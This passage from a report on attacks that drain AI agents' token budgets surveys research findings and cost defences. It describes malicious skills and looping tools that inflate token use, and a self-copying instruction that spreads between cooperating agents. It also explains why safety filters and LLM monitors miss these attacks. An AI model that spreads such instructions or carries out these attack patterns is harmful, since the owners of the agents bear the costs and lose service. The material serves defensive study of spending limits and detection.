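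In OpenClaw, a malicious skill can also add cost through the length of its instructions. OpenClaw puts the instructions of every enabled skill into the context at every call, whether or not the agent uses the skill, so overlong instructions increase P in every session. Dong and colleagues haven't measured how much this would cost.

### Tools that send the agent in circles

A session can become expensive even if no single tool is. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 simple malicious tools to an agent's ordinary ones. Some appear to be stages of a careful review, such as analysis, validation and refinement. Each call looks reasonable on its own, but each stage directs the agent to the next, and the last sends it back to the first.

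The attacker needs more access here than in Zhang and colleagues' study, because someone has to install the tools. But the tools can be trivial, and the attacker doesn't need optimised wording.

Lee and colleagues ran the coding agent Qwen-Code on the same seven programming problems with and without the malicious tools. The tools multiplied total token use by factors ranging from 5.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142 with MiniMax-M2, which went from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. GLM-4.6 had a lower factor, 101, but used 33.8 million tokens, five times as many as MiniMax-M2. If all 33.8 million were input tokens, they would cost $135 at the Opus 5.5 price, or about $7 if the agent read them all from the cache.

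Some of these sessions ran until they hit the experiment's limits and produced no answer, so a user would at least have known that something was wrong. A simpler agent used up to 14.6 times as many tokens under the attack. On difficult science questions, its accuracy hardly changed with most models, while its token use rose between 2.5 and 10.8 times. On a set of programming exercises, accuracy fell below 10% with three models.

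Lee and colleagues tested NoWait against the attack. NoWait shortens a model's reasoning by suppressing the words it produces when it pauses to reconsider. Token use still rose as much as 15.4 times, because the loops add calls and NoWait only shortens the reasoning within each call.

The largest factors from these papers have little in common:

| Source | Largest factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
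| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | A session's total input with the input of its own first call |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens with those for the same queries and an honest tool, in a simulator |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | All tokens with those for the same problems without the malicious tools |
| Dong and colleagues | 7, or 9 in a failed session | Context used with that for the same request and an honest skill, in a working installation |

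The factor from OpenClaw is the smallest and probably the closest to what an owner would see, since the agent could use its other tools to get around the attack. But the request was for a single headline, and the same skill would have more calls to inflate in a longer task.

### Spreading from one agent to another

When several agents work together, one agent's message becomes part of another's context. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Beyond Max Tokens*, used this to spread an attack. They gave one agent an instruction that made it repeat the instruction as its reply and send it to itself and its neighbours. The agent's next turn then starts the same way, and every neighbour that complies also spreads the instruction. An agent counts as blocked if, from some point on, it gives only this reply.

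In groups of ten agents that shared their conversation, the self-copying instruction blocked 30–92% of them, depending on the model and the software. A cruder instruction, to repeat the last action 100 times and ask the others to do the same, blocked 31–64%, and did slightly better with GPT-3.5. The difference was clearer when each agent could talk only to certain others, in arrangements such as chains, rings and trees. There, the self-copying instruction blocked 57–98% of the agents and the cruder one 32–82%. The self-copying instruction spread fastest through a star, in which every agent talks to a central one, and peaked there in about four turns.

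These experiments used models from early 2025 or before, and they counted blocked agents, not tokens or money. The earlier formula suggests that if ten blocked agents each add a message every round and all read the whole shared conversation, together they read about 100 times as much as one agent talking to itself, because there are ten times as many readers and each has ten times as much to read.

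### Why content filters miss these attacks

Safety filters usually check for harmful material, such as violent text, or for writing that seems unnatural, and a padded search result contains neither. *Beyond Max Tokens* gave two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, the full record of each session, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked sessions. Asking the agent's own model whether it should abort worked no better, probably because the long lists looked like a required part of using the tool.

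The same paper tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The attack scored between 11 and 15, depending on the model used, while legitimate tools' descriptions scored as high as 39 to 94. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text would let the attack through and might block a legitimate tool.

These monitors did often flag the decoy puzzles of Kumar and colleagues, though the guardrails that Kumar and colleagues tested themselves had caught none. This may be because the later tests put the decoys in the user's question, where an unrelated puzzle stands out, rather than in a retrieved document.

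*CORBA* had a similar result with a language model that watched the agents' messages. The model was told to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, and a message that contains only an instruction to pass it on has none of these. It stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks.

A filter that looked for signs of a loop instead might also flag honest tools, since their results can call for repeated use too. Search results can continue on another page, and a failed test has to be run again after the programmer fixes the error. *OverServe* (2026), a study of attacks that combine a malicious tool with a prompt, used language models as reviewers. When reviewing a tool's code, they were told that it is normal for a tool to suggest using other tools and then checking again. When reviewing users' prompts, they were told to flag explicit demands to keep calling a tool, but to accept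 a prompt that names a tool once and states an ordinary goal. Both rules are sensible, but a loop made of ordinary suggestions can satisfy them.

The online shop in Hoff's example could recognise the botnet only by comparing visits with purchases. The equivalent check for an agent compares what the session has spent with how far the task has progressed. The host can make this check because it has the user's task, the history of calls and the budget, but a filter that reads one tool result at a time can't.

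## Why do agents run up bills when nobody attacks them?

The malicious tools in the previous section keep an agent working by giving it reasons to make another call. A badly formatted reply or a corrupted record can do the same by accident. If nothing counts the calls or adds up their cost, the agent may get stuck in a runaway loop, making calls until somebody notices.

### How a runaway loop forms

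Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched thousands of open-source agent projects for such loops. They found one in the planner of LiteRAG, which asks a language model for a plan and then tries to parse the reply into a form the program can use. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and calls the model again. It also calls the model again if parsing succeeds but the program rejects the plan. The loop ends only when a plan passes both stages, because the program sets no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

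A developer could easily miss this fault, because the loop ends quickly as long as the model usually writes an acceptable plan. The loop becomes expensive when the model keeps failing, for example because a new version formats its plans differently. An attempt that uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 4 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. At one attempt every ten seconds, the loop would cost $14.40 an hour, or about $346 a day.

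In some loops, each failed attempt also makes the next one more expensive. Whenever its model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA adds a request for a real answer to the context and calls the model again. The context grows with every empty reply, as it did with padded tool results.

### Exits and limits

Bisheng, another open-source project, calls its model in a loop. When the model requests a web search, the program adds the request to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches, which it usually does, though nothing in the program forces it to.

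Hou and colleagues distinguish an exit like this from a limit that always applies. A limit of 20 model calls would end the loop whatever the model wrote. An exit may never trigger if it depends on the model's replies, a tool succeeding, or a remote service changing its status. An attacker who can influence the model's replies or the tool's results can also stop it from triggering.

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the basic loop of model calls and tool calls. The popular frameworks let developers limit the number of rounds, and LangChain, one of the best known, warns that disabling its limit may cause an infinite loop. But developers sometimes leave these limits out or put them where they don't cover the whole loop.

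Suppose one agent writes a report and a second agent evaluates it. The writer may take at most ten turns. If the evaluator rejects the report, the program starts the writer again and resets its count to zero. After 50 rejections, the writer could have taken 500 turns without ever exceeding its limit. To stop this loop, the program would have to limit evaluations or keep one count of the writer's turns for the whole job.

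### A search of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues built a scanner that looks for unlimited loops in an agent's source code without running it. It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common form, because a loop may not look like one in the code. A developer can create one by registering a tool or by linking a workflow step back to an earlier one. The scanner then maps which operations can lead to which others and finds the cycles. It keeps those that can repeat something costly, such as a model call, or keep adding to the agent's stored text. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

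The researchers ran the scanner on 6,549 Python projects, each with at least one star on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 340 suspicious loops. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that seemed harmless, which left 74 alerts. Two of the researchers examined each alert and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six loops had effective limits, but in places where the scanner couldn't recognise them.

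| What keeps the loop going | Faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to earlier ones | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent as new input | 7 | 2 |
| Starting, delegating to or evaluating other agents | 5 | 4 |

All 68 loops lacked an effective limit. Hou and colleagues also recorded contributing causes, and some loops had more than one. A tool's result controlled the retries in 28 loops, the model's output determined when the loop stopped in 26, and 23 had no proper exit. In 19, growing messages or stored data made the problem worse.

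The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, which suggests that loops with no limit are uncommon in public agent code, at least among projects built with these frameworks. The frameworks' default limits may be part of the reason, since the scanner counted them as protection. A session can still be expensive under a default limit if each round is expensive.

The true rate is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis, the filter kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed faults, so it may have discarded others in the original run. By checking alerts from two other methods, they also found seven faults that their own had missed, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects in which the scanner had already found something suspicious and did not look for missed faults in the other 6,285.

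A higher count still wouldn't show how much money these loops waste. Hou and colleagues confirmed the faults by reading code, and a loop with no limit may go years without running too long. They also excluded loops in which the code is sound but the agent makes no progress.

### How outsiders can trigger these faults

Hou and colleagues assume that an attacker could set off one of these loops with an ordinary input, such as a document that causes repeated errors, but they didn't test this on the projects they found. Luo, Dai and colleagues did test whether outsiders could exhaust agents' resources. Their paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, reports 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 popular open-source agents they examined. CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, has assigned numbers to 15 of these vulnerabilities.

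These attacks used up a server's memory or disk space rather than the owner's token budget, but they exploited similar gaps in the limits. One agent could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. It allowed 30 seconds for each download, enough for about 300 megabytes, and limited the number of turns in each session. But it never deleted the files and had no limit on their total size, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full. At 300 megabytes each, 34 files would fill the 10-gigabyte disk that Luo and colleagues used by default.

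The testing program AgentDoS first searches an agent's code for places where a user's request can make the agent store data without checking its size. A language model then writes requests intended to reach those places. The program measures how much memory or disk space each request uses and has the model improve the most promising ones. This took about six hours and $44 in model fees per agent. The program needed the agent's source code to find the weak points, but the finished attacks were plain requests that anyone could send through the agent's web interface.

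Luo and colleagues ran each agent on the minimum hardware it required, so a larger server would take longer to exhaust. They also point out that an attacker can fill a server almost to its limit and stop. The next honest user's request then causes the failure, and the owner may take it for an accident.

### What accidental loops have cost

The most expensive case here, which involved no attacker, comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on the Google-owned security firm's fieldwork. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an agent that corrected anomalies in a global financial services company's accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.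 The bill was about $50,000, a figure Pogorelec (2026) also reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

By these numbers, the agent made more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. On Opus 5.5, $3.33 buys more than 800,000 input tokens. So the agent was probably making many calls at once, and either sending very large contexts or also calling other expensive services. The imagined planner above, which makes one small call every ten seconds, would take nearly five months to spend $50,000.

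An agent that works this fast can spend money before the billing system reports it. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, an article for the technology site InfoQ, Wiggers reports warnings from practitioners that cloud billing runs about a day behind. An alert based on the bill would have reached the financial company long after the money was spent.

Wiggers also mentions an agent that rented $6,531 worth of oversized machines within 24 hours in May 2026. Its job was to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to experiment with internet routing. A limit on tokens wouldn't have prevented the bill, because the agent overspent on computers. The overspending wasn't entirely an accident, since some of the hobbyists noticed the agent and deliberately gave it pointless work.

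Smaller bills can also build up unnoticed. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his AI usage dashboard at dinner and found that a weekend coding session had cost him $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reported in Fortune that the charges went automatically to a card, $1,000 at a time. If Jenkins had paid in advance and turned off automatic renewal, the session would have stopped when the balance ran out.

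A spending limit may not work. In the forum post *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user of Deep Research Max, a Google research agent, reported setting a spending cap of €1 and later raising it to €8. The user complained that the agent had been stuck for 92 hours and that Google's support staff expected payment. This is one customer's side of a dispute, so it is weaker evidence than the other cases.

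None of these cases shows how common such bills are. A company that loses money this way has little reason to publicise it.

### Sound code, no progress

A coding agent typically edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and edits the file again. This loop is intentional, and the program may have a sensible limit on the number of rounds. But if the agent has misunderstood the bug, it can go through many rounds without getting closer to a fix, and each costs as much as a useful one. The source code is the same whether or not the agent is making progress, so a scanner can't find the problem.

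Several studies have found that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places. One of them, Qwen Code, used 44.1% more input tokens and 38.0% more output tokens when it failed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found the same pattern across 35 releases of coding-agent software, and suggests that failing agents get stuck in loops of editing, testing and reading that make no progress.

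However, failed tasks may need more work simply because they are harder. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing four runs of the same agent on the same task. In the more expensive runs, the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same file far more often. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In these experiments, much of the extra spending on a task therefore seems to have gone on repetition.

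The amount of repetition depends on the model. About half of the file views and edits by the more expensive models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were repeats on the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often and repeated themselves less.

Bai and colleagues compared the same models on 230 tasks that all of them solved and 100 that none did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens per task on the unsolved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues think models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task, so they keep exploring and retrying. If the two million were all input tokens, they would cost $8 at the Opus 5.5 price, or 40 cents if the agent read them all from the cache. That is little next to $50,000, but a company that runs thousands of tasks could pay it many times a day without any single session looking like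 an emergency.

The software around the model can also raise the cost. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, newer releases of this software used more tokens per task but solved no more tasks. The initial prompt had grown by about 8%, and token use closely followed the number of model calls (correlation 0.941). An owner who installs an update may therefore see the bill rise for no obvious reason.

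Vague instructions from users also add a small but consistent cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that cutting a full task specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token spending by 29.7%, with increases on every task measured. The agents also needed 16.4% more turns to succeed.

An owner can't rely on the agent to predict these costs. When Bai and colleagues had models estimate their token use before starting a task, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's estimates were systematically too low. A trial run is more informative. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, predictions of what a task would cost under other instructions and reasoning settings had a typical error of 36% after one run costing 11 cents, compared with 161% without a trial. This helps when the agent will repeat the task, but a one-off task is already done by the time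 the trial ends.

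## Do spending limits and stopping rules protect the victim?

Agents can't reliably predict what a task will cost, but the host can track what a session has spent and stop making model calls once it reaches a limit. The limit works the same way whether the spending comes from an attack, a bug or a hopeless task. It doesn't make the attack more expensive for the attacker, so its value depends on how much it saves the victim and how much legitimate work it interrupts.

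### Four checks before every call

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence against their attacks and tested it with strict, moderate and relaxed thresholds. The host makes four checks before each model call and ends the session if any of them fails. The moderate thresholds were as follows.

| Check | Moderate limit |
|---|---|
| Context size | 20,000 tokens in one call, 50,000 in the session |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 new tokens, or three times the first call's input |
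| Tool calls | Five rounds in a row, three calls in one round, 15 calls in the session |
| Cumulative cost | $0.10 at list prices |

The growth check compares each call's input with the previous call's. If p_t is the number of input tokens at call t, the growth is Δp_t = p_t − p_(t−1). The host stops the session if

Δp_t > 10,000, or if Δp_t / p_1 > 3 and Δp_t > 2,000.

The first condition catches very large results. The second catches results that are large for that session, and its 2,000-token minimum keeps small results from triggering it when the first call was tiny. If a session starts with 2,000 tokens, a 7,000-token result ends it, because 7,000 is 3.5 times the starting context. The same result would not end a session that starts with 5,000 tokens.

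Steady growth can get past this rule. If a session starts with 2,000 tokens and a tool returns 3,000 more on every call, the session never breaks the rule, but 20 calls would cost $2.44 on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching. The cost check would end that session after the fourth call, when the input alone would have cost just over 10 cents.

### How well the checks worked

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attack sessions offline, and the checks stopped all of them under all three sets of thresholds. The growth check triggered first in 40 sessions. Without it, most kinds of attack lasted until the fourth, fifth or sixth call instead of the second, and five of the six kinds spent 4 to 15 times as much before another check stopped them.

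A replay can't show how an attacker would respond, because the recorded tool results stay the same whatever the host does. In smaller live tests, the host stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and the other two ended even earlier because the provider rejected their oversized requests. In a separate MCP setup, the host blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 legitimate four-step tasks finish.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated what an attacker who knew the moderate thresholds could achieve. They constructed six sequences of calls that stay below the growth limits. One adds 9,999 tokens at every call, one short of the limit, and another makes the model write a lot instead of reading a lot. The other checks stopped all six, and the most expensive cost $0.105. The sequences weren't run in live sessions, but the result follows from the cost check, which ends a session once spending passes 10 cents.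 An attacker can therefore exceed that limit only by the cost of the last call.

That call can be expensive, and the cost check can't block it for being too costly because it counts only money already spent. On Opus 5.5, a call that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 32,768 costs about 74 cents. A host could fix this by calculating the most the next call could cost, from its input and its output cap, and comparing that with the remaining budget.

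The growth check raised two false alarms in 1,050 honest sessions, or 0.19%. Both happened in sessions with small first calls, and a minor change to the formula removed them. The researchers wrote the 210 tasks behind these sessions themselves, simulated the tool results and allowed at most eight rounds. Other work could trigger far more false alarms. The 125,000-token research paper in the first section would exceed even the relaxed growth limit of 50,000. The cost limit can also be too low for an expensive model. The harmless 17-cent web search on Opus 5.5 from the same section would pass the 10-cent limit after its third call, just before the model wrote the answer.

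A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens on the context, did nearly as well in these tests. It stopped all six kinds of attack with no false alarms, but it acted later, after 26% of the attack's cost on average, compared with 5% for the adjusted growth check. The ceiling may be good enough for an owner who only wants to avoid a large bill.

### The price in interrupted work

The limit on tool calls would have interrupted more legitimate work than any other limit. Zhang and colleagues recorded 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, on jobs such as reconciling data and debugging. The moderate limit of five consecutive rounds of tool calls would have cut off all 60 at the sixth round.

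They then changed the rule so that a long run of tool calls counts against a session only if its context is also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the 10-cent limit still stopped seven of them. The defence still stopped all 41 replayed attacks. The researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the rule, so the lack of interruptions is weak evidence that it suits other work.

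A host can also release money as a task advances. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 tasks of ten steps each, with the other three checks turned off. Each task ran once with a fixed budget of 10 cents and once with a budget that rose to 13 cents after the host had verified seven steps, and to 16 cents after it had verified all ten. The agent couldn't raise the budget by reporting its own progress. It completed 22 tasks with the rising budget and 13 with the fixed one.

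Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the value of checking progress, because the rising budget also allowed more spending. All nine tasks that ran out of money under the fixed budget had completed nine of their ten steps. The median session with the rising budget cost only 11.4 cents, so a fixed budget of 13 cents might have done just as well. The order of the runs may also have mattered. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-budget run went first. About 15% of its input then came from the cache, compared with 43% when it went second, and the larger share would have made the same work cheaper.

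Checking progress should matter most when a session spends money without making any. The rising budget would stop such a session at 10 cents, while a fixed 16-cent budget could let it spend the full amount. But the host needs a way to verify progress. In the experiment, it had a list of steps and the correct answers, and the owner of an agent that takes open-ended requests usually has neither.

### Shrinking old results

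A host can make a session cheaper by removing old text from the context instead of ending the session. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies in 144 sessions on models from two providers: keeping all earlier results in full, deleting them, or replacing each one with a short summary of the facts, which ordinary code produced without calling a model.

On tasks that repeated the important facts at each step, keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more than summarizing or deleting it. On tasks that needed facts from earlier results, agents working from summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, about as many as with the full text. They completed only 2 of 12 when the text was deleted.

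These tasks were well suited to summaries. Each had three tool steps and required a result such as a sum or the highest score, so a program could pick out the facts to keep. A program would have much more trouble picking out the sentence of a web page that a later step will need. If a language model writes the summary instead, the host also pays for that call.

Removing padding has the same difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' small test on GPT-5.5, the host stripped the padding from each result, and the last call's input was within eight tokens of its length in an ordinary session. But the researchers had added the padding themselves, so they knew exactly what to remove.

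### Few tools have limits of their own

Zhang and colleagues also read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories containing MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, or software that connects agents to those servers. They found at least one safeguard in 17 (18%). Nine limited repeated steps, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text and one limited cost. Some had more than one of these limits, but none had all four.

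The audit's result is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the audit couldn't detect limits that owners set when they install a tool, and a tool server usually can't see what a session has cost. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, the maintainers replied that limiting what goes back into the context is the host's job. The search for unlimited loops in the previous section is better evidence about hosts, since it examined the agents' own code.

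### From one session to the whole account

A cap on each session doesn't limit the number of sessions, so the total cost can keep growing for as long as the attacker can trigger more. If each session is capped at 10 cents, 100,000 attacked sessions that reach the cap cost $10,000. The cap still saves money, since the same number of sessions would cost $71,500 at 71.5 cents each, the median cost of an attack session in Zhang and colleagues' study.

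That can happen quickly if the agent is open to the public. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett imagined a botnet that could start 100,000 sessions in three minutes if the service could handle them. An attack by content is likely to be slower, because the attacker has to wait for victims' agents to fetch the material.

An account-wide cap limits total spending, but an attacker who uses it up shuts out honest users. Suppose honest users run 100,000 sessions a month at 1.4 cents each, the median for benign sessions in Zhang and colleagues' study, or $1,400 in total. If the owner sets a monthly cap of $3,000, an attacker who starts on the first of the month can exhaust it with 30,000 ten-cent sessions. The agent then stops working until the owner raises the cap or the month ends. With a cap of $20,000, the attacker needs about 200,000 sessions to exhaust it, but the owner may lose $20,000.

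A lower spending cap saves money but makes an outage easier to cause. The best level depends on what an outage would cost. A hobbyist would probably prefer to lose the service, while a busy online shop might prefer to pay the bill. Separate caps for each service reduce the damage in either case. If a company gives its public chatbot its own cap, an attack on the chatbot won't stop the company's coding agents.

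### What the providers' caps do

Most of the large model providers now offer spending caps that stop service when reached. The table compares these caps, which are all monthly, using OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Mistral's *Usage limits*.

| Cap | What it covers | What happens at the cap | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
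| OpenAI hard limit | An organisation or one project | Requests fail | Not instantly, so spending can go slightly over |
| Anthropic spend limit | An organisation or one workspace | Requests fail | No figure given |
| Gemini API project cap | One project | Requests fail | Within about 10 minutes, though agent sessions may overrun |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | New requests fail, but those in progress finish | Not instantly |
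| Mistral spending limit | One workspace | Requests fail | No figure given |

OpenAI customers have to turn on the hard limit. A spend alert only sends a notification, and traffic continues. In an earlier forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff said project limits only sent notifications, although the documentation described them as hard limits.

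Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on its three standard tiers, and a customer can set a lower cap. A cap on the customer's default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, so the owner of such an agent needs a cap on the whole organisation.

Google's ten-minute delay can be expensive. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns that customers must pay for whatever they spend in that time. PPC Land, a marketing news site, mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, or $100 per ten-minute delay. The agent in the previous section that spent about $50,000 in under an hour would have spent more than $8,000 in ten minutes. Google also warns that agent sessions may overrun a project's cap, which may help explain the Deep Research Max user's complaint about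 a failed cap.

When the balance on a prepaid Google account reaches zero, every access key in every project on the account stops working at once. Automatic top-ups prevent this, but they also let an attacker spend more of the owner's money, up to any monthly limit the owner has set on top-ups.

Lifting a cap during an attack is risky too. On Google Cloud, a cap that the owner lifts by hand to restore service won't trigger again that month unless the owner also sets a higher amount. An owner who doesn't know this could face the rest of the attack with no cap.

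Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock, which long had no built-in spending cap for individual users. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* explains how customers could build one. A version that used billing data lagged by about an hour, while one that used logs of model calls worked almost in real time.

AWS's general budgeting tool, AWS Budgets, is much slower. Its information typically updates every 8 to 12 hours, as stated in AWS documentation quoted by Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell. According to another guide on AWS re:Post, the tool's alerts don't stop spending by themselves. Customers can set up automatic responses, such as blocking access, but these wait for the same updates. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that someone with a stolen key could keep spending for hours,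 long enough to run up $14,000 at Claude's prices on Bedrock.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which adds dollar limits for each user and group. Ross Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reported that administrators can block spending beyond the limit. According to AWS's Chinese-language announcement, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, the gateway enforces budgets before a request reaches the model. If it works as described, it avoids the long wait for billing data.

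### Rate limits that count cost

A determined attacker can use up a monthly cap in an hour and leave the service down for weeks. A rate limit restricts use over a shorter period, such as a minute, so it slows the loss and gives the owner time to react. Many rate limits count requests, but requests to a language model vary widely in cost. A limit of ten requests a minute allows ten short questions at a fraction of a cent each, or ten prompts that each produce 66 cents' worth of output.

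Model providers therefore count tokens as well. On the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers, a customer using Opus 5.5 can send 2 million input tokens and receive 400,000 output tokens a minute. That costs $16 a minute at list prices, so an attack running at the full rate would reach the tier's $500 monthly cap in about half an hour. These limits are too high to protect a small customer's budget, though customers can set lower ones for each workspace.

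Anthropic's input limit also excludes tokens that the model reads from the cache. This helps honest customers with long sessions, but rereading is the part of an agent's bill that grows with the square of the number of calls. The same tier allows 4,000 requests a minute. If each request reread 200,000 cached tokens, the cost would be $160 a minute, and none of those tokens would count toward the input limit. Few attackers could reach that rate, but a limit on tokens can still exclude most of the cost.

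Anthropic also limits how far a customer's usage in any minute can rise above its recent peak. This slows a sudden surge, but an attacker who increases usage gradually can still reach the ordinary limit.

Depending on a customer's billing history, Google's Gemini API may refuse requests once the customer has spent $10 within ten minutes on the lowest paid tier, or $200 on the higher ones. Because the limit is in dollars, it automatically accounts for the different prices of input, output and cached text. If a $200 limit had applied to all of the $50,000 agent's spending, the loss would have been about $1,200 an hour. Such a limit would also reduce what customers lose during Google's ten-minute delay, if Google measures the spending quickly enough. Even so, an attacker who caused $200 of spending every ten minutes would exhaust the middle tier's $2,000 monthly cap in 100 minutes.

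The owner of a public agent can set similar limits for each user. A common method is the token bucket, whose name has nothing to do with language-model tokens. Each user has an allowance that refills at r dollars an hour up to a maximum of B dollars, so the user can spend at most B + rt dollars in t hours. With a maximum of 50 cents and a refill rate of 5 cents an hour, one user can spend at most $1.70 in a day. An honest user with an occasional long task can still spend 50 cents at once, which a flat limit of 5 cents an hour would prevent.

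To enforce a spending limit strictly, the host has to set aside the most a call could cost before making it, then return what the call didn't use. Anthropic does something similar with its limit on input tokens. It estimates a request's input at the start and corrects the estimate as the request runs.

AWS offers per-user limits in AgentCore, its service for running agents. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS announcement, explains that these limits can cover requests, tokens and how long a user keeps connections open, because agents run up costs in different ways. In separate guidance, AWS recommends slowing sustained heavy use and cutting off individual runaway sessions, so that a surge in legitimate use slows the service without stopping it.

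Per-user limits are much weaker if an attacker can open many accounts. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker in the example above could spend $1,700 of the owner's money a day. In an attack by content, the agent runs up the cost while working for an honest user, so it uses up that user's allowance instead of the attacker's.

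## Why did spam pay, and does draining an agent pay?

Spending limits reduce the victim's loss, but whether anyone attacks depends on what the attacker can gain. Researchers have worked out what spammers gain in some detail, partly by infiltrating their systems, but estimates for attacks on agents still rest mostly on assumptions.

### One sale in 12 million messages

Storm was a botnet that sent spam from hijacked computers, and its operators passed instructions to those computers through relays. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues ran eight of these relays. They changed the links in the spam instructions that passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Storm would have sent these messages anyway. The copy took no card details, so the researchers counted each visitor who reached the purchase page as a sale.

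| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.27% |

The 26-day campaign drew 28 orders, all but one for male-enhancement products. Together, the orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages, with one sale for every 12.4 million. Anyone advertising by post would lose nearly all the money they spent at that response rate, since a million paper letters cost at least $250,000 to produce and deliver. Botnets charged just under $80 to send a million emails.

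Even that price was too high for this campaign. Most spammers advertised other people's shops for a commission, which for pharmacies was about half of each sale. At that commission, a spammer would have earned less than $4 per million messages, for a net loss of about $76. Kanich and colleagues estimated that hiring a botnet would have made sense only at a twentieth of the going rate.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, so the researchers suspected that its operators ran the campaign themselves, using machines they had already hijacked. Consistent with this, the pharmacy campaign used the same address lists as the campaigns that recruited new machines for the botnet. If they were right, the main expense was the work of two or three good programmers. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign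 earned about $7,000 a day, and would earn roughly $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously.

These figures all rest on 28 sales, and chance alone could have made it 20 or 40. Some of those customers might also have left without paying. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply their rates to different campaigns.

If the figures are even roughly right, a tiny charge would have ended this business. A thousandth of a cent per message comes to $10 per million messages, more than the campaign earned from them. But it was hard to make spammers pay. They moved to hijacked machines when mail providers began to block known senders, and they varied their wording and sent more messages when filters began to recognise them. Of the 40,864 Storm machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive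 any instructions, yet enough messages still arrived to produce sales. Proof of work, which would have made senders spend computing time, faced the same problem, because a spammer could have made other people's computers do the work.

### What spammers couldn't easily replace

Besides sending messages, a spammer needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a way to take card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the one whose loss would hurt the business most. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders with shops selling medicines, herbal products, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software.

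The 76 test orders with payment records went through only 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This percentage is weighted by how much spam advertised each shop, not by the shop's revenue. It also assumes that all shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, which the test orders largely confirmed.

Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, with one Russian registrar accounting for almost 40% of the domains. But concentration matters only if spammers can't switch to another provider. Levchenko and colleagues reasoned that losing a resource costs a spammer the price of a replacement plus the sales missed while arranging it. By that measure, the bank account was especially costly to lose.

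| Resource | Price of a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
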